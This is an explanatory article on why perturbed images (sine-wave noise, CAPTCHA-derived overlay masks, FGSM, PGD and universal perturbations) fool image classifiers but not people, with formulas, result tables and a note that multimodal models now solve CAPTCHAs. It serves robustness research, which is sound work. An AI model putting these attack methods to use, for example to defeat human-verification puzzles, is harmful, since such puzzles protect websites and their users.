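# Why perturbed images mislead vision models but not people

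## What are these perturbed images, and how does a classifier read them?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a label from a list, such as "panda" or "school bus". The best classifiers label standard test photographs at least as accurately as people do. But changes that barely affect a person's ability to recognize what a picture shows can make the same classifiers output a wrong label. A perturbation is any change to an image that leaves the label people consider correct the same. Perturbations vary widely in size and in how they are made.

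### One photograph, three changes

If you add a sine wave to a photograph of a panda, faint stripes appear at regular intervals across the frame. A repeating pattern added this way is called periodic noise. A person still sees a panda, with stripes over it, but a classifier often outputs a different label. In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) added one fixed wave to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and measured the fool ratio, which is the share of images whose predicted class changes. When the wave could change a pixel by up to 10 of its 255 brightness levels, the fool ratio was around 40%, and at 20 levels it was around 70%. Random noise under the same limits changed the predicted class for 8% to 20% of the photographs.

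Another way to perturb the original panda image is to lay a half-transparent grid over it. The grid is an overlay mask, and its opacity is its weight in the blended image, from 0 (invisible) to 255 (nothing else visible). A person sees a panda behind a grid, but a classifier may name an unrelated object. In *Seeing Through the Mask*, Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues (2024) built such masks from circles, diamonds, squares and a knit pattern. They based the masks on those used by hCaptcha, a service that uses picture puzzles to tell human website visitors from bots. Accuracy fell sharply in every classifier they tested.

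The last change is the best known. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) computed a pattern of tiny pixel changes for one photograph of a panda and one network, GoogLeNet. Each change was about as large as the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. A person still sees the same panda, but the network's label became "gibbon", as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts. This is an optimised perturbation, meaning one computed from a model's gradients or answers to make that model err.

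These comparisons have weaker evidence about people than about classifiers. Tsuzuku and Sato wrote only that their wave "seems" not to change people's answers, and Jabary and colleagues left a detailed human evaluation for future work.

### From pixels to class scores

A classifier receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional network processes these numbers with filters, which are small grids of weights, often 3 by 3, that slide over the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. For example, a one-row filter with weights −1, 0 and 1 gives 0 for three pixels with brightness values of 90, 90 and 90, but 40 for values of 90, 90 and 130. It therefore responds to edges where the picture brightens from left to right. The network then sets negative results to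 zero, or applies a similar function, and passes the resulting map of responses to the next layer. Successive layers combine edges into corners, textures and eventually parts of objects. Many networks also shrink the maps between layers, so that a late filter draws on a large region of the original picture.

The last layer turns the final responses into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. With only two classes and logits of 5 for "panda" and 3 for "gibbon", the network gives "panda" a probability of 88%. Despite that high probability, a perturbation that lowers the "panda" logit by 1.1 and raises the "gibbon" logit by 1.1 changes the label to "gibbon".

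Vision transformers instead start by cutting the image into square patches, which they treat as a language model treats words (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*). An image 224 pixels square yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The model multiplies the 768 numbers in each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector, adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position, and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence. Layers of self-attention then alternate with small networks that process each vector separately. In self-attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. The match between one patch's query and another patch's key determines how much of the second patch's value goes into the first patch's updated vector. After the last layer, the model computes the logits from the class token alone.

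Convolutional networks have more assumptions about images built into them than transformers do. As Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out, every layer of a convolutional network works on small neighbourhoods and treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. A transformer's attention layers cover the whole image from the start, and the model has to learn from data how the patches are positioned relative to one another.

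Image-text models add a second encoder. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced the standard example, CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. One encoder, either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, maps an image to a vector, and the other maps a text to a vector of the same length. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors) of true pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. To classify a photograph, the user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a panda.", and CLIP outputs the class whose text vector is closest in angle to the image vector. The text vectors stay fixed while the images vary, so they act as the weights of an ordinary final layer. A perturbation therefore causes errors in CLIP the same way it does in other classifiers, by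 moving the image vector until another class scores higher.

### Pictures as sums of waves

Periodic noise is easiest to understand by its spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. Broad shading has a low frequency, and fine hair or grain has a high one. The Fourier decomposition rewrites any image without loss as a sum of waves of different frequencies, directions and strengths.

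A row of four pixels is enough to show it. Let their brightness be 130, 90, 90, 90. This row is the sum of a constant level of 100, a wave with one cycle (20, 0, −20, 0) and a wave with two cycles (10, −10, 10, −10). For a square image N pixels wide, the discrete Fourier transform finds the strength of each wave:

S(u, v) = Σₘ Σₙ x(m, n) · exp(−2πi(um + vn)/N)

Here x(m, n) is the pixel in row m and column n, while u and v count cycles down and across the image. Adding periodic noise of two cycles and strength 10 to the row turns it into 140, 80, 100, 80. All four pixels change, but only one entry in the Fourier description does, as the two-cycle wave goes from 10 to 20. A grid with sharp edges changes more entries, because it consists of a wave at the grid's own frequency and others at whole multiples of it.

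The content of photographs is spread unevenly over the frequencies. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) averaged the spectra of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and found most of the strength at low frequencies. But classifiers can use high frequencies too. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on images stripped of all but their highest frequencies, the models reached 50% accuracy using detail that is nearly invisible to people.

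### Computing a perturbation against a model

To keep an optimised perturbation small, researchers usually cap the change to each colour value. A limit of 4/255 means that no value may move by more than 4 of its 255 steps; the customary symbol for the limit is ε. Within it, the attacker wants the change that most increases the model's loss, the number that training tries to make small. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for every colour value, whether raising it makes the error better or worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every value by the full limit in the harmful direction:

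x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain how such small changes can add up to a large effect. If a unit multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and adds the results, its output changes by εmn when every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. For a unit connected to all 150,528 numbers of the photograph, with weights of size 0.01 and a limit of 4/255, that change is about 24. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift the output by about 0.06. The calculation is exact for a linear model, and Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for it to apply to them too. The success of such a crude method supports this argument, but does not settle which properties of the image the perturbation exploits.

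Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

After each step, the projection Π moves any value outside the limit back inside it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses, which led them to conjecture that no method using only gradients would do much better.

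FGSM and PGD tailor the perturbation to one image, while a universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the label of most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built one by going through 10,000 training photographs in turn. Whenever the current pattern failed on a photograph, they added the smallest extra change that would move that photograph into another class, then trimmed the pattern to a limit of 10 brightness levels. On 50,000 photographs not used in the computation, the patterns for six networks changed the labels of about 78% to 94%, depending on the network. The patterns also worked on other networks. The one computed for VGG-19 changed more than half the labels in each of the other five.

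Tsuzuku and Sato's sine wave is close to this border. They tried many waves on the networks and kept the frequency that changed the most labels. But they used the models' answers to choose only two numbers, the cycles down and across, rather than a separate value for each pixel.

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from perturbations optimised against it as training goes on. Mądry and colleagues write it as a contest, in which an inner step finds the perturbation δ that raises the loss most and an outer step adjusts the weights to lower that worst loss:

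min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Training on perturbed images reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, it cut the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network still classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack in their tests. Such training is meant to protect only against the set of perturbations that the trainer allowed.

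### How far an overlay moves a pixel

Overlay masks fall well outside that set. Where a mask covers the picture, the new pixel value is a blend:

x′ = (1 − a)x + am

where x is the old value, m the mask's value and a the opacity as a fraction. An opacity of 128 out of 255 gives a ≈ 0.5. Two neighbouring pixels of brightness 100 and 180 under a white shape become about 178 and 218. Their difference drops from 80 to 40, so the content keeps half its contrast. A black pixel under the same white shape rises from 0 to 128, which is 32 times as far as a limit of 4/255 allows. Jabary and colleagues found their most effective masks between opacities of 50 and 170, a range with this example near its middle.

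An overlay changes the picture by a(m − x), which depends on the picture beneath, whereas periodic noise adds the same numbers to every photograph (apart from values cut off at black or white). An overlay also weakens the evidence for the right answer and adds new edges at the border of each shape, and designing one requires no knowledge of the model. An optimised perturbation, by contrast, barely changes the picture's contrast and works because its signs exactly match those of the model's gradient.

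A perturbation limited to 4/255 gives a viewer almost nothing to ignore, but a viewer who names the panda behind a grid has clearly seen the grid and discounted it. Overlays and optimised perturbations may therefore need different explanations. One result weakly supports this. When Jabary and colleagues combined FGSM with their masks, the results generally got worse. However, their score rewarded image quality as well as lost accuracy, so the finding does not show that the two effects interfere inside the network.

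### What a mechanistic explanation has to do

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, requires a mechanistic explanation to name internal variables and the causal paths between them, predict what happens on new examples, and remain valid when someone edits those variables. "The grid confuses the network" only describes the failure. The variables are usually features, which are properties of the input that a network represents. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define features as directions in the space of the network's activations. These directions can overlap, which is called superposition. Researchers often search for them with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a few active features.

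Suppose a grid laid over a picture of a panda makes a classifier label it "fence" because the grid's lines activate a feature for wire mesh. If this explanation is right, it should let us predict which other patterns cause the same error, and suppressing the feature should restore the label "panda". A heat map of the pixels that influenced the answer would not be enough evidence, because it shows where the network is sensitive but not what it computes there. A probe, a small classifier trained to detect "mesh" from the activations, would not be enough either, because a network can contain information it doesn't use.

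The most direct test is activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on the clean photograph and on the perturbed one, copies a chosen internal state from the clean run into the perturbed run, and measures how much of the right answer returns. With M as the measure, for example the panda logit minus the fence logit, the recovered share is

ρ = (M patched − M perturbed) / (M clean − M perturbed)

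A value near 1 means the copied state restores nearly all of the lost behaviour, and a value near 0 means it restores almost none. Zhao warns against drawing strong conclusions from a single patch, since a network may compute the same thing along several routes, and a state from one run may not fit the context of the other. The evidence is stronger when researchers also delete the state and patch unrelated ones as a control.

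Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation faithful only if it matches the model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. A simplified formula that correctly predicts which waves will change a label may therefore still be wrong about how the network arrives at the new one.

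## How much do overlay masks lower accuracy for models and for people?

In Jabary and colleagues' largest test, a mask of circles at 50% opacity lowered the accuracy of five of the seven classifiers from between 85% and 94% to below 10%. Six of the seven lost less accuracy under a mask of diamonds at the same opacity.

To choose the shapes, Jabary and colleagues collected 1,600 images from hCaptcha and labelled them by hand. The best classifier, a vision transformer called EVA01, named 94% correctly. They found geometric patterns among the images that models got wrong, and recreated the circles, squares and diamonds. The knit mask is their own variation on the diamonds, with overlapping shapes. They then laid the masks over about 10,000 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They shrank the photographs to 128 by 128 pixels, a standard size for CAPTCHA puzzles.

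### Losses by shape and model

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost at 50% opacity. ConvNeXt and ResNet are convolutional networks. The rest are vision transformers, probably including the two RoBERTa entries.

| Model | Accuracy without mask, 128 px (%) | Circles, 128 px | Squares, 128 px | Diamonds, 128 px | Circles, full size | Squares, full size | Diamonds, full size |
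|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 85 | 83 | 73 | 61 | 62 | 56 | 34 |
| ResNet | 90 | 80 | 88 | 87 | 60 | 68 | 69 |
| EVA02 | 93 | 70 | 70 | 55 | 44 | 42 | 26 |
| ViT-L-14 | 91 | 67 | 60 | 43 | 30 | 27 | 12 |
| ViT-H-14 | 93 | 86 | 79 | 33 | 49 | 31 | 7 |
| RoBERTa-B | 85 | 84 | 83 | 71 | 90 | 84 | 61 |
| RoBERTa-L | 94 | 91 | 86 | 60 | 63 | 53 | 25 |

On the small images, ViT-H-14 lost 86 points of accuracy under circles and 33 under diamonds. It lost 48 points under circles at 30% opacity, more than it did under diamonds at 50%. ResNet is the exception to this order, since it lost slightly more accuracy under squares and diamonds than under circles. Its accuracy also collapsed at much lower opacity. Under circles at 20% opacity, ResNet lost 64 points and ViT-H-14 lost 21.

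Masks can push the right class out of a model's five highest-scoring classes. Without a mask, ViT-H-14's top five included the right class for 99% of the small images, but this fell to 28% under circles at 50% opacity. ConvNeXt's accuracy could fall to 1.6%, far below the 10% expected from guessing among the ten Imagenette classes, because the models could choose from all their classes, including the many that never appeared in the images.

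Losses were mostly smaller at full resolution, where ViT-H-14 lost 49 points under circles and 7 under diamonds. Resolution may not be the only reason, because the full-resolution test included only photographs that every model had labelled correctly without a mask, and such photographs are probably easier to recognize with a mask too. This selection also meant that every model started at 100% accuracy, so RoBERTa-B, which started at 85% on the small images, had more accuracy to lose at full resolution.

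The name "RoBERTa" is confusing here because it belongs to a family of language models that cannot read pictures. Jabary and colleagues chose the two RoBERTa entries as supposedly robust models, but they cite only a paper on text and do not name the image encoders. The models probably come from OpenCLIP, an open-source collection of CLIP models. *Load Pretrained Multi-modal Weights*, a page of the ITRA software manual, lists OpenCLIP's base-sized RoBERTa text encoders with the image encoder ViT-B/32 and the large one with ViT-H/14. If Jabary and colleagues used these models, RoBERTa-L and ViT-H-14 have image encoders of the same basic design. Yet on the small images, diamonds lowered RoBERTa-L's accuracy by 60 points and ViT-H-14's by 33. Differences in training or input size would then have to explain the gap.

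### Image quality is a poor substitute for a human test

In place of a human test, Jabary and colleagues used a quality score that combines four comparisons with the original image:

- Structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions, makes up 35% of the score.
- Peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures pixel error, makes up 25%.
- LPIPS, which compares the activations that the two images produce in a neural network, makes up another 25%.
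- Cosine similarity makes up the remaining 15%.

A picture can score badly on all four measures and still be easy for people to identify. LPIPS also depends on a neural network, so it may share the models' differences from human vision.

The quality score does help compare the masks with one another. In a separate test, Jabary and colleagues measured how many places the right class dropped in the models' rankings. Squares and diamonds at opacity 140 out of 255 and the knit mask at 170 all had a quality score of 0.18. On average, squares pushed the right class down by 135 places, diamonds by 91 and the knit mask by only 9. The full results are in Jabary's thesis, *Rethinking Adversarial Examples* (2025). At 66% opacity, the knit mask lowered five models' accuracy by 8 to 28 points, while circles lowered it by 63 to 80. Overall damage to the image, at least as this score measures it, therefore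 cannot explain the errors. The amount of the picture each mask covers may still contribute, because the researchers fixed the number and nesting of the shapes but not their total area.

The finding that adding FGSM generally worsened the masks' scores comes from a preliminary search for good settings, which used one CLIP model and only 5 to 20 images per combination. Jabary cautions that the search results do not represent the whole dataset or other models.

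### Six people and five models

A later study that shares two authors with the first, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), tested people as well as models. It used a mask made of a seven-by-seven grid of hexagons, each with a smaller hexagon inside it, because this mask had caused the most errors in some of the study's models. Six people sorted Imagenette photographs into the ten classes with no time limit. They saw 25 photographs at each of four mask opacities (0, 64, 96 and 128 out of 255). Five models labelled the complete dataset, and this time they could choose only among the ten classes.

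| Accuracy (%) | No mask | Opacity 64 | Opacity 96 | Opacity 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 100.0 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| ResNet50, fine-tuned on masks | 99.9 | 99.1 | 97.4 | 87.2 |
| DINOv2-B | 100.0 | 99.3 | 95.8 | 86.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.3 | 96.3 | 87.4 | 69.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.7 | 98.2 | 90.0 | 59.5 |
| ResNet50 | 99.9 | 89.3 | 52.1 | 26.2 |

At opacity 128, the ordinary ResNet50 classified about 25% of the images correctly, while people classified more than 90% correctly. The two best models each got about 87% right. One was a ResNet50 that Zimmerli and colleagues had trained further on photographs with triangle masks, and the other was DINOv2-B, a vision transformer that learned from 142 million unlabeled images.

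At opacity 64, three models scored higher than the human average, and at 96 the fine-tuned ResNet50 still did. These results do not support Zimmerli and colleagues' conclusion that people were more robust at every opacity. People also saw only a small sample of the images and got 7% of those wrong at the highest opacity, yet Zimmerli and colleagues describe the 13% as images that people identify correctly.

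Each human average comes from 150 answers, so 93.3% means ten mistakes. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 88% to 96%, with its lower end just above the best model's score. But one careless participant or difficult photograph could account for several of the mistakes. In the extreme case where the 150 answers hold no more information than 25 independent ones, the interval would be about 77% to 98%, which includes the scores of the two best models, DINOv2-B and the fine-tuned ResNet50. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people do better than the other three models at opacity 128, but it is too small to show whether they do better than these two.

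Limiting the answers to ten classes also made the task much easier for the models. Zimmerli and colleagues applied the same mask at opacity 128 to the full ImageNet validation set, which has 1,000 classes. The mask turned 60% of DINOv2-B's initially correct answers into errors, and 79% of CLIP ViT-B/16's. People might find 1,000 classes harder too, but they were not tested on the full set.

The human comparison did not include the strongest models. Attacks on DINOv2-G, which is about 13 times the size of DINOv2-B, succeeded only 18% of the time on the 1,000-class test. Circles at opacity 140 had a success rate of 87% against a CLIP ViT-H/14 but only 12% against SwinV2-L, another strong model, which computes attention within small windows of the image. Hexagons at opacity 128 had a success rate of 47% against SwinV2-L, so resistance to one mask does not guarantee resistance to another.

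### Opaque shapes reverse the result

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found that models were more accurate than people when opaque shapes covered parts of the picture. They covered ImageNet photographs with 150 to 1,000 overlapping squares, circles, stars and similar figures, which hid 62% to 93% of the object on average, depending on the number of shapes. Nineteen students took part in the wider study, which included five other kinds of distortion. The students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 categories.

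Averaged over all strengths of the geometric distortion, people were right 34% of the time, and the best participant reached 40%. A large vision transformer called EVA-G scored 81%. Li and colleagues also tested two multimodal models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 61% and GPT-4o scored 54%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 21%, below the human average.

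An opaque shape removes the parts of an object it covers, so the viewer has to infer the object from what is left, whereas a half-transparent mask only lowers the contrast of those parts. Li and colleagues suspect that the models sometimes relied on the background instead of the object. The models' mistakes also differed from people's. Agreement stayed below 0.5 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means errors on exactly the same images. People could no longer identify many of the heavily covered pictures, so those pictures do not count as perturbed images in the sense used so far.

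The difference in opacity may not explain the whole reversal, since Zimmerli and colleagues' participants had unlimited time and fewer categories to choose from. Training may also contribute. Li and colleagues suggest that some models recognize hidden objects well because they were trained to fill in missing parts of images, as EVA was. But BEiT-v2 was also trained this way, and its two versions scored only 11% and 12% under the geometric shapes, where guessing would give about 6%.

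### What newer multimodal models can do

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and CAPTCHAs have since become a much weaker barrier to AI. According to *Perceptual Gaps* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have little difficulty with the usual text and image puzzles. *VIPER Strike*, presented at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, reports success rates of up to 93.2% on visual reasoning puzzles and higher accuracy than humans on most of its benchmarks. The six providers whose puzzles it covers do not include hCaptcha, which Jabary and colleagues still called undefeated in 2024.

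Some current models also tolerate ordinary image damage well. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed 167 of 170 clean diagrams exactly. At two levels of blur, it transcribed 165 and 167. It transcribed 153 under strong JPEG compression and 160 under even stronger compression.

People still do much better than models on some other unusual images. *HueManity* (2025) hid pairs of characters in coloured dots, like those in colour-blindness tests. People read them with high accuracy, while multimodal models often answered with unrelated characters or whole phrases. On the visual illusions and anomalies in *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), people scored 93% and the best model scored 69%, while guessing would score 29%. The models tested included OpenAI's o3, from 2025, so newer ones may do better. But in *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), which uses problems chosen to be easy for people,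 none of the 38 models scored above 60% on fine-grained visual tasks such as counting objects.

These newer results do not cover recognition through half-transparent masks, so they do not show whether the best models of late 2026 still do worse than people on images like those of Zimmerli and colleagues.

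## Why does a single periodic pattern disturb a convolutional network?

An overlay mask contains many spatial frequencies and lowers the contrast of the picture beneath it. The effect of a sine wave is easier to work out mathematically because the wave has only one frequency and leaves the picture's contrast unchanged. Tsuzuku and Sato started from Goodfellow and colleagues' idea that deep networks behave almost like linear functions. They proved that, for a stack of convolutions with nothing else in between, the most disruptive small change is a single wave.

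### A convolution can only rescale a wave

A convolutional filter slides along a row of N pixels. Tsuzuku and Sato assume that the edges wrap around, so the last pixel's right-hand neighbour is the first pixel. Sliding the filter is then the same as multiplying the pixels by a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above moved one place to the right. For the filter [−1, 2, −1] and 8 pixels, the first row is 2, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1 and the second is −1, 2, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

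If you move a wave along by one pixel, its crests fall in different places, but its frequency and height stay the same. In the complex notation of the Fourier transform, a wave of k cycles has the value exp(2πikn/N) at pixel n, and moving it by one pixel multiplies every value by the same number, exp(2πik/N). A convolution adds up weighted copies of its input, each moved by a different distance. When the input is a wave, every copy is a multiple of that wave, and so is their sum:

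output = H(k) · input, with H(k) = Σⱼ w(j) · exp(2πikj/N)

Here w(j) is the filter's weight at distance j from its centre, and the size of H(k) is the gain, the factor by which the wave grows or shrinks. The waves diagonalise the matrix, which means that when it is written in terms of waves instead of pixels, it has the values H(k) on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so it doesn't mix frequencies.

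For [−1, 2, −1] on 8 pixels, the gain is 2 − 2cos(2πk/8):

| Cycles across the 8 pixels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of one layer | 0 | 0.59 | 2 | 3.41 | 4 |
| Gain of three layers | 0 | 0.20 | 8 | 39.8 | 64 |

A wave with zero cycles is a uniform brightening, which this filter removes. With four cycles, the brightness alternates from pixel to pixel. If the wave has height e, a pixel raised by e has two neighbours lowered by e, so the output there is e + 2e + e = 4e. Random noise that raises or lowers each pixel by e has less effect, because the three contributions then have random signs and their sum has a typical size of √(1 + 4 + 1) · e, or about 2.4e.

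The gains of stacked layers multiply, so three such layers turn the alternating wave into one of height 64e. Together they act as a single filter with weights −1, 6, −15, 20, −15, 6, −1, and random noise comes out at √924 · e, or about 30e. The ratio of wave to noise has grown from 1.6 to 2.1 because every layer amplifies the fastest waves most, and only part of the noise consists of them.

This also shows why the most effective perturbation is a single wave. Any perturbation is a sum of waves, and the layers process each one separately. For a fixed total squared change, an attacker gets the largest output by putting all of it into the frequency with the highest gain.

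Real layers have many channels, and the first layer's input channels are red, green and blue. The gain at each frequency is then a small matrix describing how much the wave in each input channel contributes to each output channel. The input that the layer amplifies most still has a single frequency, but its strength can differ between colours. Tsuzuku and Sato used a simpler test wave than the theory allows, with the same values in all three colours.

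The proof does not determine which frequency has the highest gain. The filter [1, 2, 1] is the same width as [−1, 2, −1], yet it multiplies a uniform brightening by 4 and removes the alternating wave. The gains depend on the weights, which the network learns in training.

### Skip connections, normalisation and stride

Many networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input back to its output and so add 1 to H(k) at every frequency. In the example, the gain for the alternating wave rises from 4 to 5 and the gain for uniform brightening from 0 to 1, but the waves stay separate. After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed number, which can be absorbed into the filter weights, and adds a constant. The constant is the same with and without the perturbation, so it cancels when the two outputs are subtracted.

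Stride complicates the result. A layer with stride 2 keeps only every other output. Consider two waves on 8 pixels:

- Frequency 3 has the values 1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, −1, 0.71, 0, −0.71.
- Frequency 7 has the values 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71.

If the layer uses stride 2 and keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh values, the fine and coarse waves both become 1, 0, −1, 0, and no later layer can tell them apart. This is called aliasing. Eight pixels are too few to show seven cycles, and the second row of numbers also describes a wave with one cycle.

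In general, a layer with stride s merges all frequencies that differ by a multiple of N/s into one group. In a two-dimensional image, each group contains s² waves, or four at stride 2. Tsuzuku and Sato prove that the input to which such a layer responds most strongly is a combination of waves from one group. The same holds for average pooling, which replaces each small block of a map with its average.

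Describing the result as a combination of "a few" waves is accurate for one layer, but strides multiply across layers. ResNet-50 shrinks a 224-pixel image to maps of 7 by 7, a total stride of 32, so each group contains 1,024 of the 50,176 frequencies. For the whole network, the theorem therefore allows quite a complicated pattern, and only a test can show whether a single wave disturbs it nearly as much.

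### One wave against four ImageNet networks

To find an effective wave, Tsuzuku and Sato tried every frequency on a batch of images and recorded the fool ratios in a heat map. They averaged the maps of four ImageNet networks and used the frequency with the highest average on all four. The table compares this wave with random noise and with the best published universal perturbation for each network, as optimised by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

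| Fool ratio (%) | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 10/255 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Single wave, 10/255 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 |
| Square-edged wave, 10/255 | 44.1 | 40.1 | 53.3 | 39.5 |
| Universal perturbation, 10/255 | 45.5 | 49.7 | 64.8 | 56.0 |
| Random noise, 20/255 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| Single wave, 20/255 | 62.3 | 68.5 | 76.3 | 63.5 |
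| Square-edged wave, 20/255 | 74.1 | 66.9 | 79.0 | 62.5 |

At 10/255, the universal perturbations changed more labels than the wave did, by 11 to 19 percentage points. Both may depend on the same weakness in the networks. When Tsuzuku and Sato decomposed the universal perturbations into waves, they found that most of their strength was at low and middle frequencies, where the heat maps showed the networks to be most sensitive.

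The square-edged version keeps only the sign of the wave, so it changes every pixel by the full limit, while a sine wave reaches the limit only at its crests and troughs. The proof fixes the total squared change, but the experiments cap the change per pixel, which makes the square-edged wave the larger perturbation. It still did slightly worse than the sine wave in two of the eight comparisons.

On the small images of CIFAR-10, the wave changed 51% to 82% of labels at the best frequency for each network and a limit of 10/255, compared with 5% to 8% for random noise. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it changed 72% to 96%, compared with 13% to 26% for noise. Setting a single pixel to full brightness changed almost no labels, although on images this small the sum of its squared changes is of a similar order of magnitude to the wave's.

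The wave failed in some cases. LeNet, a small early network, changed only 0.4% of its labels on handwritten digits, even at 30/255. VGG changed none of its labels on photographs of house numbers, under either the wave or random noise. A network that gives every image the same label would also show no changes.

To check whether convolution is responsible, Tsuzuku and Sato tested a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, in which each unit in the first layer has its own weight for every pixel. On most of the small-image datasets, its heat map lacked the weak spots seen in the convolutional networks' heat maps. This fits the theory, but fully connected networks are also much worse classifiers, so the type of layer may not fully explain the difference.

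### Where the linear argument stops holding

Real networks usually pad the edges of an image with zeros instead of wrapping them around. They also set negative values to zero after most convolutions, so frequencies no longer stay separate. In the example, the first layer turns the alternating wave into 4e, −4e, 4e, −4e and so on. Setting the negative values to zero leaves 4e, 0, 4e, 0, which contains two frequencies instead of one: a constant 2e and an alternating wave of height 2e. On a photograph, the resulting mix of frequencies also depends on the picture beneath the wave.

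Setting negative values to zero is probably essential to the effect. ResNet-50, GoogLeNet and DenseNet average each final map over all positions before they compute the class scores, and a wave averages to zero because its crests and troughs cancel. If these networks were completely linear, a wave could change a score only if aliasing turned it into a constant. With final maps of 7 by 7, this happens only to waves whose numbers of cycles across and down the image are both multiples of 7. Yet Tsuzuku and Sato found that networks respond similarly to whole ranges of neighbouring frequencies. Zeroing negative values can explain this, since it turns part of any wave into a constant that survives the averaging. The linear theory explains how the wave grows inside the network, but not why the label changes. Tsuzuku and Sato expected only that waves would disturb the hidden layers, and warned that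 the linear approximation might not hold well in deep networks.

They attribute the similar response to neighbouring frequencies to the small size of the filters. When they trained one layer of 3-by-3 filters to respond as strongly as possible to a chosen wave, the layer also responded strongly to waves of similar frequency. The gains of [−1, 2, −1] also rise gradually, from 2 to 3.41 to 4.

Tsuzuku and Sato also noticed that LeNet and DenseNet resisted the wave better than the other networks on small images. They attribute this to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. Max-pooling is nonlinear and mixes frequencies, so the proof does not cover it. But max-pooling is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because standard VGG networks have five max-pooling layers and VGG was the most easily fooled network on both ImageNet and CIFAR-100. The usual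 DenseNet for small images also uses average pooling rather than max-pooling.

### Heat maps and procedural noise

Yin and colleagues made similar heat maps in 2019. In their ImageNet map, nearly all waves except those with the lowest frequencies caused an ordinary ResNet-50 to make many errors. Tsuzuku and Sato, however, found ImageNet networks fairly resistant to the highest frequencies. The results are compatible because Yin and colleagues' map stops at 31 cycles in each direction, while a 224-pixel image can show up to 112.

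Some of their waves reduced accuracy to below 30%, and stronger ones reduced it to below 10%. By their formula, the crests changed the brightness by about 25 levels out of 255 for the weaker waves and about 39 for the stronger ones, compared with at most 20 in Tsuzuku and Sato's ImageNet tests.

Yin and colleagues also found a case in which frequency was a poor predictor of whether training would help. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise that had the same average strength at each frequency as artificial fog. The network's accuracy on the foggiest images was 46%, compared with 74% for a network without this training. Fog and noise can have the same strength at every frequency and still look different, because their waves line up differently.

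Two studies from the same period showed that a pattern can disturb a network without being a perfect wave or being chosen with any knowledge of the network. Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, filled images with small, scattered striped patches. They drew 1,000 such patterns at random, each changing pixel values by at most 12 brightness levels. The median pattern changed 56% of VGG-19's labels, 47% of ResNet-50's and 35% of Inception v3's. Random noise changed 21%, 26% and 13%, although it moved every value by the full 12 levels.

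Images vary widely around these averages. For Inception v3, a quarter of the images changed label under at most 0.3% of the patterns, and another quarter did so under more than 65%.

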